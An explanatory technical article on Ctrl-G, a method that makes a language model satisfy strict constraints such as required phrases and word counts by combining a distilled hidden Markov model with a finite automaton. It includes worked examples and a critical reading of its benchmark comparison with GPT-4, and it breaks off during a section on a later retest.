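# Ctrl-G, the framework from Guy Van den Broeck's group for text generation under guaranteed constraints

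## Why strict rules are hard for a language model

Ctrl-G makes a large language model write text that obeys a strict rule, such as containing a certain phrase and staying within a certain length. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the choice of each word during writing. Zhang, Kung and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, and they illustrate it with a story that has a missing passage.

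One task is to fill a gap in a story. Before the gap, somebody has "defeated a small squad"; after it, the text resumes with "are few humans left". The missing passage must contain the phrases "alien mothership" and "far from over", run to 25 to 30 words, and fit the text on both sides. In Ctrl-G's 27-word version, the heroes beat a fleet of ships and "take down the alien mothership", but "their problems are far from over". The passage ends with "There", so the story continues "There are few humans left". A person would write such a passage by drafting, counting and redrafting, but a language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and can't go back to change earlier tokens.

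Honghua Zhang and Po-Nien Kung share first authorship of the paper, and Guy Van den Broeck and Nanyun Peng are its senior authors. All the work was done at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Van den Broeck is a professor of computer science and directs the StarAI Lab, which combines machine learning with formal logic and probabilistic reasoning. Ctrl-G is an example of the approach he argues for in the abstract of a 2026 talk, on ETAPS's *Guy Van den Broeck* page, which is to put old-fashioned algorithms for manipulating symbols inside today's language models.

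### The missing probability

Ctrl-G steers a language model, referred to here as the base model. Given the text so far, the base model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the text ends or reaches its token budget, the maximum length n. The base model's probability for the whole text is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each token drawn.

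A constraint is a rule that a finished text either satisfies or violates. Satisfying it is easy if nothing else matters: the two phrases plus 22 copies of "the" would meet the letter of the alien task. What one wants is the base model's own distribution over texts, with every violating text struck out and the rest scaled up so that the probabilities again sum to one. This is the target distribution. By Bayes' rule, it can also be sampled one token at a time:

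$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far, constraint}) \;\propto\; p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) \times p(\text{constraint} \mid \text{text so far, next token})$$

The base model already supplies the first factor. The second is the completion probability, which is the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if this token comes next and the base model continues from there.

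*Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2024) uses the opening "The weather is" and the constraint that the text must contain "winter". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model gives "cold" a probability of 0.2 and "lovely" 0.4, and that 30% of its continuations after "cold" mention winter, against 5% after "lovely". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.06 for "cold" and 0.02 for "lovely". "Cold" is then three times as likely as "lovely" under the target distribution, although it is half as likely under the base model.

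The trouble is that nobody can compute the 30% and the 5% exactly. The completion probability is a sum over every possible continuation that leads to a compliant text:

$$p(\text{constraint} \mid x_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{x_{t+1:n}\ \text{such that}\ x_{1:n}\ \text{complies}} p(x_{t+1:n} \mid x_{1:t})$$

With GPT-2's vocabulary and 30 tokens still to write, there are about $10^{141}$ possible continuations. Requiring the text to end in "in the park" fixes perhaps three of those tokens and still leaves about $10^{127}$. The constraint is trivial to check, so the difficulty lies in the base model. Each probability it assigns depends on all the preceding tokens, so the computation for one continuation can't be reused for another that begins differently.

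Rejection sampling avoids the sum by letting the base model write freely and discarding every text that breaks the rule. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls it the simplest unbiased method, and it samples exactly from the target distribution. But if only one text in a million complies, finding one takes a million attempts on average.

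### Earlier remedies

The easiest remedy is to state the rule in the prompt. Current models often follow a single rule but much less often follow several at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to twelve rules at a time, such as a banned letter or an exact number of paragraphs, and checked every answer with a program. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, followed all its rules in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer, and allowing five attempts per prompt let models handle only one or two more rules. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), wording a requirement negatively lowered compliance with exact word counts and with keyword rules. Better models will presumably comply more often, but a prompt can't guarantee compliance.

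Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, has the same weakness. In *NeuroLogic Decoding*, Lu, West and colleagues (2020) found that GPT-2 still added unlisted ingredients to recipes after training on hundreds of thousands of them. Ten times more training data improved compliance only modestly. They argue that training makes the output resemble the examples, and that a model can do much of this by copying the examples' style without learning the rule.

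Their own remedy, NeuroLogic, is a search method that keeps a small set of partial drafts and extends them all at each step. It discards drafts that can no longer comply and ranks the rest by a mix of the base model's probability and progress towards the required words, while keeping drafts that have met different parts of the rule. However, the rule enters the score only as a penalty, and NeuroLogic returns the best draft among those that satisfy the most clauses, which may not be all of them. Zhang and colleagues add that the space to search grows exponentially with the length of the text.

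A more direct approach is to train a second neural network to estimate the completion probability. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict, from every opening fragment of a finished text, whether the whole text had the desired property. They then multiplied the base model's probabilities by the classifier's, as in the formula for the target distribution. This lets the system look ahead. In one test, it had to finish a Shakespearean couplet with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables "clear" would already have rhymed, but the system wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" landed on the tenth. However, it met all the requirements of metre, rhyme and sentence ending in only 44% of couplets, and Yang and Klein acknowledge that the method "cannot fully guarantee" the property.

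Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, refined the idea in a system called NADO, trained on the base model's own samples. They proved that if the estimate is always within a factor δ of the true completion probability, the output distribution for a text of length L differs from the target by less than (2L + 2) ln δ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound doesn't help when a token makes compliance impossible but the network still gives compliance a small positive chance. This case matters most for a strict rule, because one such token is enough to break it. The networks are also trained for a particular constraint, so a new kind of constraint requires retraining.

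At each step, masking forbids the tokens after which no compliant text is possible and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, describe how the software library Outlines does this quickly by working out in advance which tokens are legal at each stage of a pattern. Their example is a decimal number built from the five strings "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask removes only "A". After ".2", a second decimal point would be illegal, so only "42" and "1" remain. Masking is fast and needs no training, and Dang and colleagues report that the OpenAI API also relies on it. They point out that it can still fail when a generated program keeps opening brackets, which is legal, until the token budget runs out with none of them closed.

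Text that follows the rule can still be nonsense. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", Guidance, another masking library, produced "silhouette of suspected ... an heavily secured.in the park", while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". Both outputs follow the rule, but almost any fragment can be continued to end in "in the park", so the mask rules out almost no tokens until the text is about to stop. By then, the sentence no longer fits that ending. In terms of the formula, masking replaces every completion probability above zero with one, so it treats a token that leads naturally to "in the park" the same as one that makes the phrase absurd. This also biases the output away from the target distribution.

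### Two components with short memories

Ctrl-G takes the completion probability from a much simpler model than the base model, one for which the sum over continuations is feasible. That model is a hidden Markov model, or HMM. It treats each token as the visible product of a hidden state, which is just a number from 1 to h. Three sets of probabilities define it:

- initial probabilities, for the hidden state at the first position;
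- transition probabilities, for moving from one hidden state to the next;
- emission probabilities, for producing each token from a given hidden state.

One state might mostly emit adjectives such as "cold" and "warm", and usually pass to a state that emits "in" or "on". Nobody assigns these roles; training sets the numbers. The probability of a text x together with a sequence of hidden states z is the product

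$$p(x_{1:n}, z_{1:n}) = p(z_1)\,p(x_1 \mid z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{n} p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\,p(x_t \mid z_t)$$

The HMM is useful here because, once its current hidden state is fixed, the earlier tokens have no influence on what follows. All continuations that pass through the same hidden state at the same position therefore have the same probabilities from there on, so a program can compute those probabilities once and reuse them. The work at each position grows with the square of the number of hidden states, and the total grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But keeping so little information about earlier tokens also makes an HMM poor at generating text, which is why Ctrl-G still gets the first factor of the formula from the base model.

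The constraint needs a form that fits this calculation, and Ctrl-G uses a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. This is a machine with finitely many states that reads a text token by token. It has one initial state and a set of accept states, and for every state and token a table gives exactly one next state. If the machine is in an accept state when the text ends, it accepts the text; otherwise it rejects it. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example for the rule that "gets cold" must appear, treating each word as one token:

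| Current state | next token "gets" | next token "cold" | any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (initial): no progress | B | A | A |
| B: the last token was "gets" | B | C | A |
| C (accept): the phrase has appeared | C | C | C |

Given "the weather gets cold in winter", the machine starts in A and stays there through "the" and "weather". "Gets" moves it to B and "cold" moves it to C, where it remains for "in" and "winter", so it accepts. Given "the weather gets warm in winter", it also reaches B at "gets", but "warm" sends it back to A, where it stays for the last two words, so it rejects. B needs a loop to itself because the second "gets" in "gets gets cold" may still begin the phrase.

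DFAs can also require an exact number of words, ban a phrase or fix how a text ends, and one can merge several of them into a single machine that enforces all their rules, as in the alien task. Unlike DFAs, nondeterministic automata (NFAs) can allow several next states for the same token, and they can be far more compact. But Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, note that even counting the texts of a given length that an NFA accepts is #P-complete, so no efficient exact method is known.

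### GeLaTo

Steering a language model with an HMM predates Ctrl-G by a year. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023), which Van den Broeck and Peng co-wrote, introduced a system called GeLaTo. The team sampled texts from a fine-tuned GPT2-large and trained an HMM with 4,096 hidden states to imitate them, a step called distillation. During generation, GeLaTo multiplied GPT-2's probability for each token by the HMM's completion probability. If no compliant continuation exists after a token, the HMM's sum has no terms and is exactly zero, so GeLaTo can never choose that token. Because the HMM is trained without using any constraint, the same HMM works for every new list of keywords.

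GeLaTo, however, could only enforce rules about keywords. The user supplied a list, and each keyword had to appear in some form, such as "caught" for "catch". The algorithm kept separate results for each possible set of keywords still to come. The number of sets doubles with each added keyword, from 8 for three keywords to 1,024 for ten. The running time is $O(2^{|\alpha|}nm)$, where $|\alpha|$ is the number of keywords, $n$ is the maximum length and $m$ is the number of distinct word endings to track.

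Zhang and colleagues write that GeLaTo left open whether the HMM's completion probability is also feasible to compute for other kinds of rule, and whether a small HMM can imitate a much larger language model well enough to guide it. How well the HMM imitates the model directly affects quality, since the text in the GeLaTo experiments improved as the HMM fit GPT-2 more closely. The Ctrl-G paper describes the jump in model size as more than a hundredfold, from about 0.1 billion parameters to models such as Llama 2, but in the main experiments it was closer to ninefold. GPT2-large has about 0.77 billion parameters, and the Llama 2 variant that Ctrl-G steered has 7 billion.

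## Generating text with Ctrl-G, step by step

The first step in Ctrl-G is to train an HMM that imitates the base model, which is slow but happens only once for each base model. The other two steps are quick and are repeated for each new constraint. The user writes a DFA that expresses the constraint, and the program combines it with the HMM to adjust the base model's probabilities during generation.

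### Distilling the HMM

Distillation begins with texts that the base model has written. In the largest experiments, the base model was TULU2-7B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples from a creative-writing dataset, using the prompt "Continue the given text:". They then sampled 5 million texts from it with the same prompt and fitted an HMM with 32,768 hidden states to those texts.

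Fitting means choosing the HMM's probabilities so that the sampled texts become as probable as possible. This also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the HMM's distribution is from the base model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{lm}} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{hmm}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\mathrm{lm}}}[\log p_{\mathrm{lm}}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\mathrm{lm}}}[\log p_{\mathrm{hmm}}(x)]$$

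The first term doesn't depend on the HMM, so the divergence is smallest when the second term, the average log-probability of the sampled texts under the HMM, is largest.

The samples contain only tokens, so training has to estimate the hidden states. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. The first uses the current probabilities to estimate how likely each hidden state is to have produced each token. The second resets the probabilities to match those estimates. For example, if half the tokens attributed to a state are "cold", that state's emission probability for "cold" becomes one half. For GPT2-large, Zhang and colleagues ran 40 rounds with 100,000 texts in each.

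An HMM of this kind describes texts of one fixed length. For GeLaTo, Zhang and colleagues therefore padded shorter samples with end-of-text tokens to the maximum length, and built the HMM so that only end-of-text tokens can follow the first one. A single HMM then covers every text up to that length.

The TULU2 HMM has about 2 billion parameters, almost all of them in two tables. The transition table has an entry for every pair of hidden states, or 32,768 × 32,768 = 1.07 billion entries. The emission table has an entry for every combination of a hidden state and one of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, or 1.05 billion entries. The total of 2.12 billion matches the size of the released file, *hmm_tulu2-7b_writing-prompts_32768*, which is 8.49 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The HMM for GPT2-large, *hmm_gpt2-large_common-gen_32768*, has the same number of hidden states but a larger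 vocabulary, so it has 2.7 billion parameters. That is more than three times as many as GPT2-large, even though the HMM is simpler than the model it approximates.

As in GeLaTo, the same HMM works for every later rule, but it is tied to its base model and, to some extent, to a kind of text. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes using Ctrl-G to make models try particular reasoning patterns, such as working backwards, while they trained on mathematics problems. Because mathematical reasoning differs so much from ordinary prose, the team distilled its HMM from 500-token continuations of 2,000 openings taken from the same problems. Letting the HMM overfit to the training problems improved control.

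### Writing the rule as a DFA

Because the token budget limits the length of every text, a DFA can in principle express any rule. The number of states it needs still matters, but standard algorithms produce a small DFA for many common rules.

For a phrase, Ctrl-G uses the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a 1977 method for finding a string in a text. A phrase of k tokens gives k + 1 states, one for each number of tokens matched so far. The algorithm is needed to work out which state the machine should move to after a mismatch. For example, if the phrase is "the more the merrier", with each word as one token, and the text so far ends in "the more the", then "more" as the next token is a mismatch. But the last two tokens are now "the more", which could begin another match, so the machine moves back to the state for two matched tokens rather than zero.

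The Aho–Corasick algorithm does the same for several phrases at once, and phrases that begin the same way share states. Zhang and colleagues needed it for CommonGen, a benchmark where the task is to write a sentence using three to five given words in any inflection. For "snow", the machine accepts a text as soon as "snow", "snowing" or "snowy" has appeared.

A length rule needs a counter. For a length of 25 to 30 words, the counter has one state for each count from 0 to 30 and another for "too many", and it accepts in states 25 to 30. Only a token that begins a new word advances the count, so the program needs the base model's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) to build the counter.

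Four operations build compound rules from simple machines. Zhang and colleagues illustrate intersection and concatenation with the three-state machine for "gets cold" and a two-state machine for "winter", which starts in D and moves to E when the word appears. Intersection, which requires both rules to hold, runs the two machines side by side. Each state of the new machine is a pair, such as AD or BE, and the machine accepts only in CE. Union accepts if either machine does, and complement swaps the accept states with the others, which turns "must contain" into "must not contain". Concatenation, which requires "gets cold" to come before "winter", merges the accept state of the first machine with the initial state of the second, leaving four states. This shortcut works for phrases because the first machine can stop at the first occurrence. For arbitrary DFAs, concatenation can take far more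 computation.

The intersection of several machines can have as many states as the product of their sizes. If every word were one token, the alien task would need 3 states for "alien mothership", 4 for "far from over" and 32 for the word count, or up to 384 combined. That is manageable, but the product grows quickly with larger machines. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied Ctrl-G to plans for household robots, where one DFA checks the plan's format and another tracks the state of the room, such as whether the dishwasher is open. For a typical task, a single combined DFA would have had 350 million states and needed 107 terabytes of memory. Meta-Ctrl kept the two machines separate, with one reading tokens and the other reading whole actions. Their state counts then added instead of multiplying, which reduced the total to 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes. For rules that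 are compact only as an NFA, Sun and Meel keep the NFA, estimate the completion probability by random sampling, and leave the rest of Ctrl-G's procedure unchanged.

### Computing the completion probability

After t tokens, with the HMM in hidden state z and the DFA in state s, $g_t(z, s)$ is the probability under the HMM that the DFA will be in an accept state when the text is complete. This probability depends on the earlier text only through z and s, because z determines the HMM's distribution over the remaining tokens and s determines which continuations satisfy the rule.

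At the end of the text there is nothing left to happen, so $g_n(z, s)$ is 1 if s is an accept state and 0 otherwise. One position earlier, the HMM moves to some hidden state z′ and emits a token x, and the token takes the DFA from s to the state δ(s, x) given by its table. Summing over all the possibilities gives

$$g_t(z, s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{x} p(x \mid z')\; g_{t+1}\big(z', \delta(s, x)\big)$$

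The program starts from position n and works backwards to position 1, filling in one table for each position. Many tokens have the same effect on the DFA. In state A of the "gets cold" machine, every token except "gets" leads back to A. The program can therefore group tokens by the DFA state they lead to:

$$g_t(z, s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{s'} g_{t+1}(z', s') \sum_{x:\, \delta(s,x) = s'} p(x \mid z')$$

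All this happens before the base model writes anything. During generation, the program knows the DFA state exactly, because the tokens so far determine it. It doesn't know the hidden state, so it keeps a probability for each one and updates these after every token with a standard procedure called the forward algorithm. The completion probability is the average of $g_t$ over the hidden states, weighted by these probabilities:

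$$p_{\mathrm{hmm}}(\text{constraint} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_{z} p(z_t = z \mid x_{1:t})\; g_t(z, s_t)$$

Ctrl-G computes this for every candidate next token and puts it in place of the true completion probability in the formula for the target distribution:

$$p_{\text{ctrl-g}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, \text{constraint}) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{lm}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) \times p_{\mathrm{hmm}}(\text{constraint} \mid x_{1:t})$$

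### A three-token example

In a toy case small enough to work by hand, the text has exactly three tokens and must contain "gets cold". The vocabulary is "gets", "cold" and "other". The HMM has two hidden states and starts in each with probability 0.5.

| Hidden state | emits "gets" | emits "cold" | emits "other" | moves to 1 | moves to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
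| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

After three tokens, g is 1 in DFA state C and 0 in A and B. After two tokens, a text in A can no longer satisfy the constraint, and a text in B satisfies it only if the last token is "cold". The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45 from hidden state 1 and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30 from hidden state 2.

After one token, a text in A must continue with "gets" and then "cold". From hidden state 1, the HMM can stay in state 1 or move to state 2 before emitting "gets", and the values just computed give the chance that "cold" follows in each case. The total probability is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.0885. The same calculation gives the other entries. A text in B can satisfy the constraint in more ways, since it can continue with "cold" immediately or with another "gets" and then "cold".

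| Tokens written | Hidden state | DFA state A | DFA state B | DFA state C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0885 | 0.5385 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.147 | 0.447 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |

Now consider "gets" as the first token. Hidden state 1 emits it five times as often as hidden state 2, so the probabilities of the two hidden states become 5/6 and 1/6. The DFA is in B, and the completion probability is 5/6 × 0.5385 + 1/6 × 0.447 = 0.523. "Cold" and "other" both leave the DFA in A, but "cold" does slightly better because it usually comes from hidden state 2, which tends to pass to state 1, where "gets" is common. If the base model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is:

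| First token | Base model | HMM completion probability | Product | Ctrl-G | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gets | 0.1 | 0.523 | 0.052 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| cold | 0.2 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| other | 0.7 | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.50 | 0.7 |

Masking changes nothing here because the rule is still achievable after any of the three tokens. Ctrl-G more than triples the chance of "gets", although "other" remains the most likely choice. If Ctrl-G draws "other", only "gets" and then "cold" have completion probabilities above zero, so Ctrl-G must choose them even if the base model gives them low probabilities. After "gets", the completion probability is 1 for "cold", 0.41 for a second "gets" and 0 for "other". Once "gets cold" is complete, every continuation has a completion probability of 1, so Ctrl-G draws the last token from the base model's probabilities.

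### Running time

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling a text takes time proportional to $nmh^2$. The factor $n$ comes from filling one table per position, and $h^2$ comes from pairing every current hidden state with every possible next one. The factor $m$ is the number of edges in the DFA, where an edge is a pair of states with at least one token leading from the first to the second. The "gets cold" machine has six edges. The program also adds up the emission probabilities of the tokens on each edge, but these sums are the same at every position, so it computes them once and stores them.

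For the "gets cold" rule, the TULU2 HMM and 30 tokens, the formula gives roughly 200 billion multiplications, which is little work for a modern graphics processor (GPU).

On CommonGen with three keywords and 4,096 hidden states, Ctrl-G took 1.1 seconds per example and GeLaTo took 69.8. With five keywords, the times were 4.6 and 143 seconds. Most of this gain seems to come from better use of hardware. GeLaTo's code processed the constraint sequentially on a CPU, while Ctrl-G stores the DFA as matrices and runs everything in parallel on a GPU. Each extra keyword still at least doubles the number of states in the intersection, which also limited GeLaTo. Ctrl-G's time roughly doubled with each added keyword, from 1.1 seconds for three to 1.9 for four and 4.6 for five.

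According to the formula, increasing the number of hidden states from 4,096 to 32,768 should multiply the work by 64, but the time for three keywords rose only from 1.1 to 4.1 seconds, probably because the GPU does much of the extra work in parallel. With TULU2-7B, the time per token grew roughly in proportion to the number of DFA edges. For a DFA of about 900 edges, Ctrl-G's extra time per token stayed constant as texts got longer, while the base model's time per token increased, so the base model accounts for most of the time in long texts.

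### Choices left to the user

A larger HMM gives better text but takes longer, and the released code offers a larger and a smaller one for GPT2-large. The user also sets a minimum and a maximum number of new tokens. A higher maximum makes the tables longer, but a low one can force awkward text, as in the toy example, where drawing "other" first left no choice about what came next.

For story editing, Zhang and colleagues sampled 128 texts for each task at a temperature of 0.7, which favours tokens that are already likely, and kept the text with the highest probability under the base model. All 128 can share the same tables, since these depend on the rule and not on the text. On CommonGen they used beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial drafts in parallel and keeps the most probable. Both methods favour the most probable texts, so the result is no longer a fair draw from the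 target distribution. That suits a writing assistant that needs one good suggestion, but it would be a drawback for anyone who wanted varied samples.

### Filling a gap

When Ctrl-G fills a gap, the base model receives only the text before the gap. Zhang and colleagues make the text after the gap part of the constraint, so the finished text must end with exactly those tokens. The completion probability then includes the HMM's probability of producing the ending, which favours passages that lead up to it. In the alien story, "are few humans left" is much more natural after "There" than after a full stop, so an HMM that has learned this pattern will favour passages that end with "There".

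During writing, how well the passage joins the text after the gap depends entirely on the HMM, which tracks the passage only as a set of probabilities over hidden states. The ranking partly corrects for this, since the released code also passes the text after the gap to the ranking function, apparently letting the base model help choose the passage that joins up best. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that standard HMMs often respond only weakly to context and describes a more direct remedy, in which a small neural network estimates the current hidden state from the base model's internal representation of the text so far. The backward tables remain valid, and decoding takes 14% longer.

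### The public code

The Ctrl-G repository on GitHub is research code, which in May 2026 had 20 commits and no packaged release. Its installation instructions still called for a 2024 version of Transformers, the standard library for running open models. The repository offers ready-made HMMs only for GPT2-large and TULU2-7B, and Ctrl-G's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows no update to them after June 2024. For any other model, users have to distil their own HMM, and the repository has a tutorial for this. They also need the model's probabilities for every candidate token at each step, so they can't use a service that returns only finished text.

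Later projects have applied the method to newer models. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* builds Ctrl-G into vLLM, a library for running language models quickly, and uses it with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also takes images. Yidou-Weng and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B and gpt-oss-20B, then adapted their system to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B by changing fewer than 100 lines of code for each. For these two new models, they skipped distillation and used an HMM that gives every token the same probability. That was enough because the token-level HMM has little effect on the output under their rules for robot plans. When they replaced the distilled HMM for Llama 3 8B with the uniform one, 273 of 342 plans did not change.

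## How Ctrl-G compares with GPT-4 and other methods

The main evidence for Ctrl-G is a story-editing study in which a 7-billion-parameter model steered by Ctrl-G outscored GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. How impressive this is depends on how much one values following the constraints relative to writing well, and on how the study chose GPT-4's answers.

### The story-editing study

Zhang and colleagues took 800 passages from CoAuthor, a collection of stories that people wrote with GPT-3.5, and split each at random into a beginning, a middle and an end. In the continuation task, a model received only the beginning and wrote what came next. In the insertion task, it received the beginning and the end and wrote the middle. They ran each task with a keyphrase rule (use one to three given phrases), a word-count rule (stay within a given range, never above 32 words), both rules or neither,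 which gave eight settings with 100 passages in each.

Four systems did every task: Ctrl-G steering TULU2-7B, TULU2-7B on its own, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The last three received the rules as plain English instructions in the prompt. Each system wrote 128 versions, and Zhang and colleagues used the most probable one in the comparison.

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the four results side by side and rated each one's grammar, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 5. They didn't know about the rules, so a missing phrase didn't lower a text's ratings. The overall satisfaction rate is the share of texts that satisfied the rule and had an average quality above 3.

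| Task and rule | Quality: GPT-4 | Quality: Ctrl-G | Success: GPT-4 | Success: Ctrl-G | Overall: GPT-4 | Overall: Ctrl-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, no rule | 4.48 | 4.13 | – | – | – | – |
| Continuation, keyphrases | 4.44 | 3.98 | 56% | 100% | 56% | 89% |
| Continuation, word count | 4.44 | 4.27 | 55% | 100% | 55% | 97% |
| Continuation, both | 4.26 | 3.96 | 59% | 100% | 57% | 90% |
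| **Continuation, average** | 4.40 | 4.08 | 57% | 100% | 56% | 92% |
| Insertion, no rule | 3.79 | 3.77 | – | – | – | – |
| Insertion, keyphrases | 3.33 | 3.56 | 60% | 100% | 41% | 76% |
| Insertion, word count | 3.53 | 3.73 | 20% | 100% | 17% | 78% |
| Insertion, both | 3.10 | 3.59 | 27% | 100% | 14% | 82% |
| **Insertion, average** | 3.44 | 3.67 | 36% | 100% | 24% | 79% |

The raters agreed only moderately. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the four texts by each rater's scores, agreement between the rankings averaged 0.449 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Small differences in quality, such as 3.79 against 3.77, therefore mean little, but the gaps in success rate are far too large to be noise.

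### Where the lead over GPT-4 comes from

GPT-4 wrote better continuations than Ctrl-G in all four settings. Among continuations that satisfied the rule, 168 of GPT-4's 170 scored above 3 for quality, compared with 276 of Ctrl-G's 300. Ctrl-G's lead of 36 percentage points on continuation therefore comes entirely from following the rules more often.

Ctrl-G also wrote better insertions than GPT-4 when both rules applied. The two were level in quality when there was no rule, but under both rules GPT-4's score fell to 3.10 while Ctrl-G's stayed at 3.59. Of GPT-4's 107 compliant insertions, 72 scored above 3 (67%), compared with 236 of 300 for Ctrl-G (79%). Filling a gap is awkward for a model that writes from left to right, and GPT-3.5 did even worse, dropping from 4.38 on continuation to 2.27 on insertion. Ctrl-G has an advantage because it treats the text after the gap as part of the constraint.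 But GPT-4 met the word-count rule in 55% of continuations and only 20% of insertions, and its prompt may have contributed to those failures, since it asked for "an appropriate sentence" to insert whatever the required length.

TULU2-7B is a closer comparison, since it is the model that Ctrl-G steers. On its own, it had an overall satisfaction rate of 21% on continuation and 6% on insertion, even after extra training on 1,000 insertion examples. Ctrl-G raised these rates to 92% and 79%. Some of the improvement in quality may not come from the steering, though. In the continuation setting with no rule, every completion probability is 1, so Ctrl-G has nothing to adjust, yet it scored 4.13 for quality and TULU2 scored 3.80. The most likely explanation is that Ctrl-G's base model was fine-tuned on creative writing before distillation. GPT-4 had no comparable preparation for the task.

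The study also didn't compare Ctrl-G with an obvious alternative, which is to generate many answers with GPT-4 and use a short program that counts words and looks for phrases to find one that complies. Zhang and colleagues already had 128 GPT-4 answers for each task, but they picked the most probable one without checking any of them against the rule. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of complying, which is GPT-4's lowest success rate in the table, ten answers would all fail about one time in nine, and 128 would all fail less than once in a trillion.

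Real attempts aren't independent, and some tasks are much harder than others. In Vasileva's tests with stacked rules, five attempts per prompt helped only slightly. But GPT-4 already complied more than half the time on continuation, so generate-and-check would probably have closed much of the gap there, and GPT-4's better prose might then have put it ahead.

Van den Broeck (2025), in *Symbolic Control and Alignment by Reasoning about Large Language Models*, summed up the study on a slide as showing that Ctrl-G "wipes the floor with GPT4", a model he described as more than 100 times bigger, though OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no parameter count. His summary fits the overall satisfaction rate, especially on insertion, but the raters preferred the quality of GPT-4's continuations. The study supports the narrower claim that a small model with Ctrl-G follows keyphrase and length rules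 in short passages far more reliably than GPT-4 does from a single prompt.

### Keyword sentences and gapped stories

On the keyword benchmark CommonGen, Ctrl-G's lead over the best earlier methods was smaller. Zhang and colleagues measured quality with BLEU-4, which scores a text from 0 to 100 by how many of its sequences of one to four words also occur in human-written references. With GPT2-large as the base model and no training on keywords, Ctrl-G scored 31.5 on the test set and GeLaTo scored 29.0. A\*esque, a successor to NeuroLogic that estimates how promising each partial draft is, scored 28.6.

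Both GeLaTo and Ctrl-G included every keyword in every sentence. They compute the same completion probability for keyword rules, so the 2.5-point difference between them probably comes from Ctrl-G's larger HMM. With a base model trained on keywords, the difference shrank to 0.3 points. Even with that training, the classifier-based method FUDGE included all the keywords in only 47% of its sentences.

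Ctrl-G also kept its 100% success rate on harder versions of the task with six to nine keywords. Without keyword training, Ctrl-G was faster than A\*esque, taking 4.1 seconds for a sentence with three keywords compared with about eight minutes. With keyword training and five keywords, A\*esque was faster, taking 11.4 seconds compared with 27.6 for Ctrl-G.

A second benchmark removes words, phrases and whole sentences from short stories and asks for replacements. It was used to compare Ctrl-G, steering a GPT2-small that had no training on this task, with ILM, a GPT2-small trained specifically for it. With 13% of the characters missing, Ctrl-G scored 85.4 BLEU and ILM 85.2. With 40% missing, Ctrl-G scored 57.2 and ILM 53.8, but ILM had been trained on stories with only about 15% missing. The scores are high because they cover the complete story, including the text that was not removed. These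 2024 results use models from 2019, so they are better evidence of how Ctrl-G compares with other ways of steering a model than of how it would compare with a current model.

### A retest with harder rules

In September 2026, Sun and Meel tested Ctrl-G on 500 rules from ten families they had chosen for being hard for DFAs. The rules were all written as regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. One family requires a keyword at an exact distance from the end of the text. Others require some keyword to occur exactly once, an even number of times, or on both sides of a separator word.

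The difficulty is the number of states. Suppose the third token from the end must be a keyword. A DFA reads from left to right with no information about where the text will stop, so its state has to record whether each of the last three tokens was a keyword. That takes 2³ = 8 states. The same constraint on the twentieth token from the end takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million.

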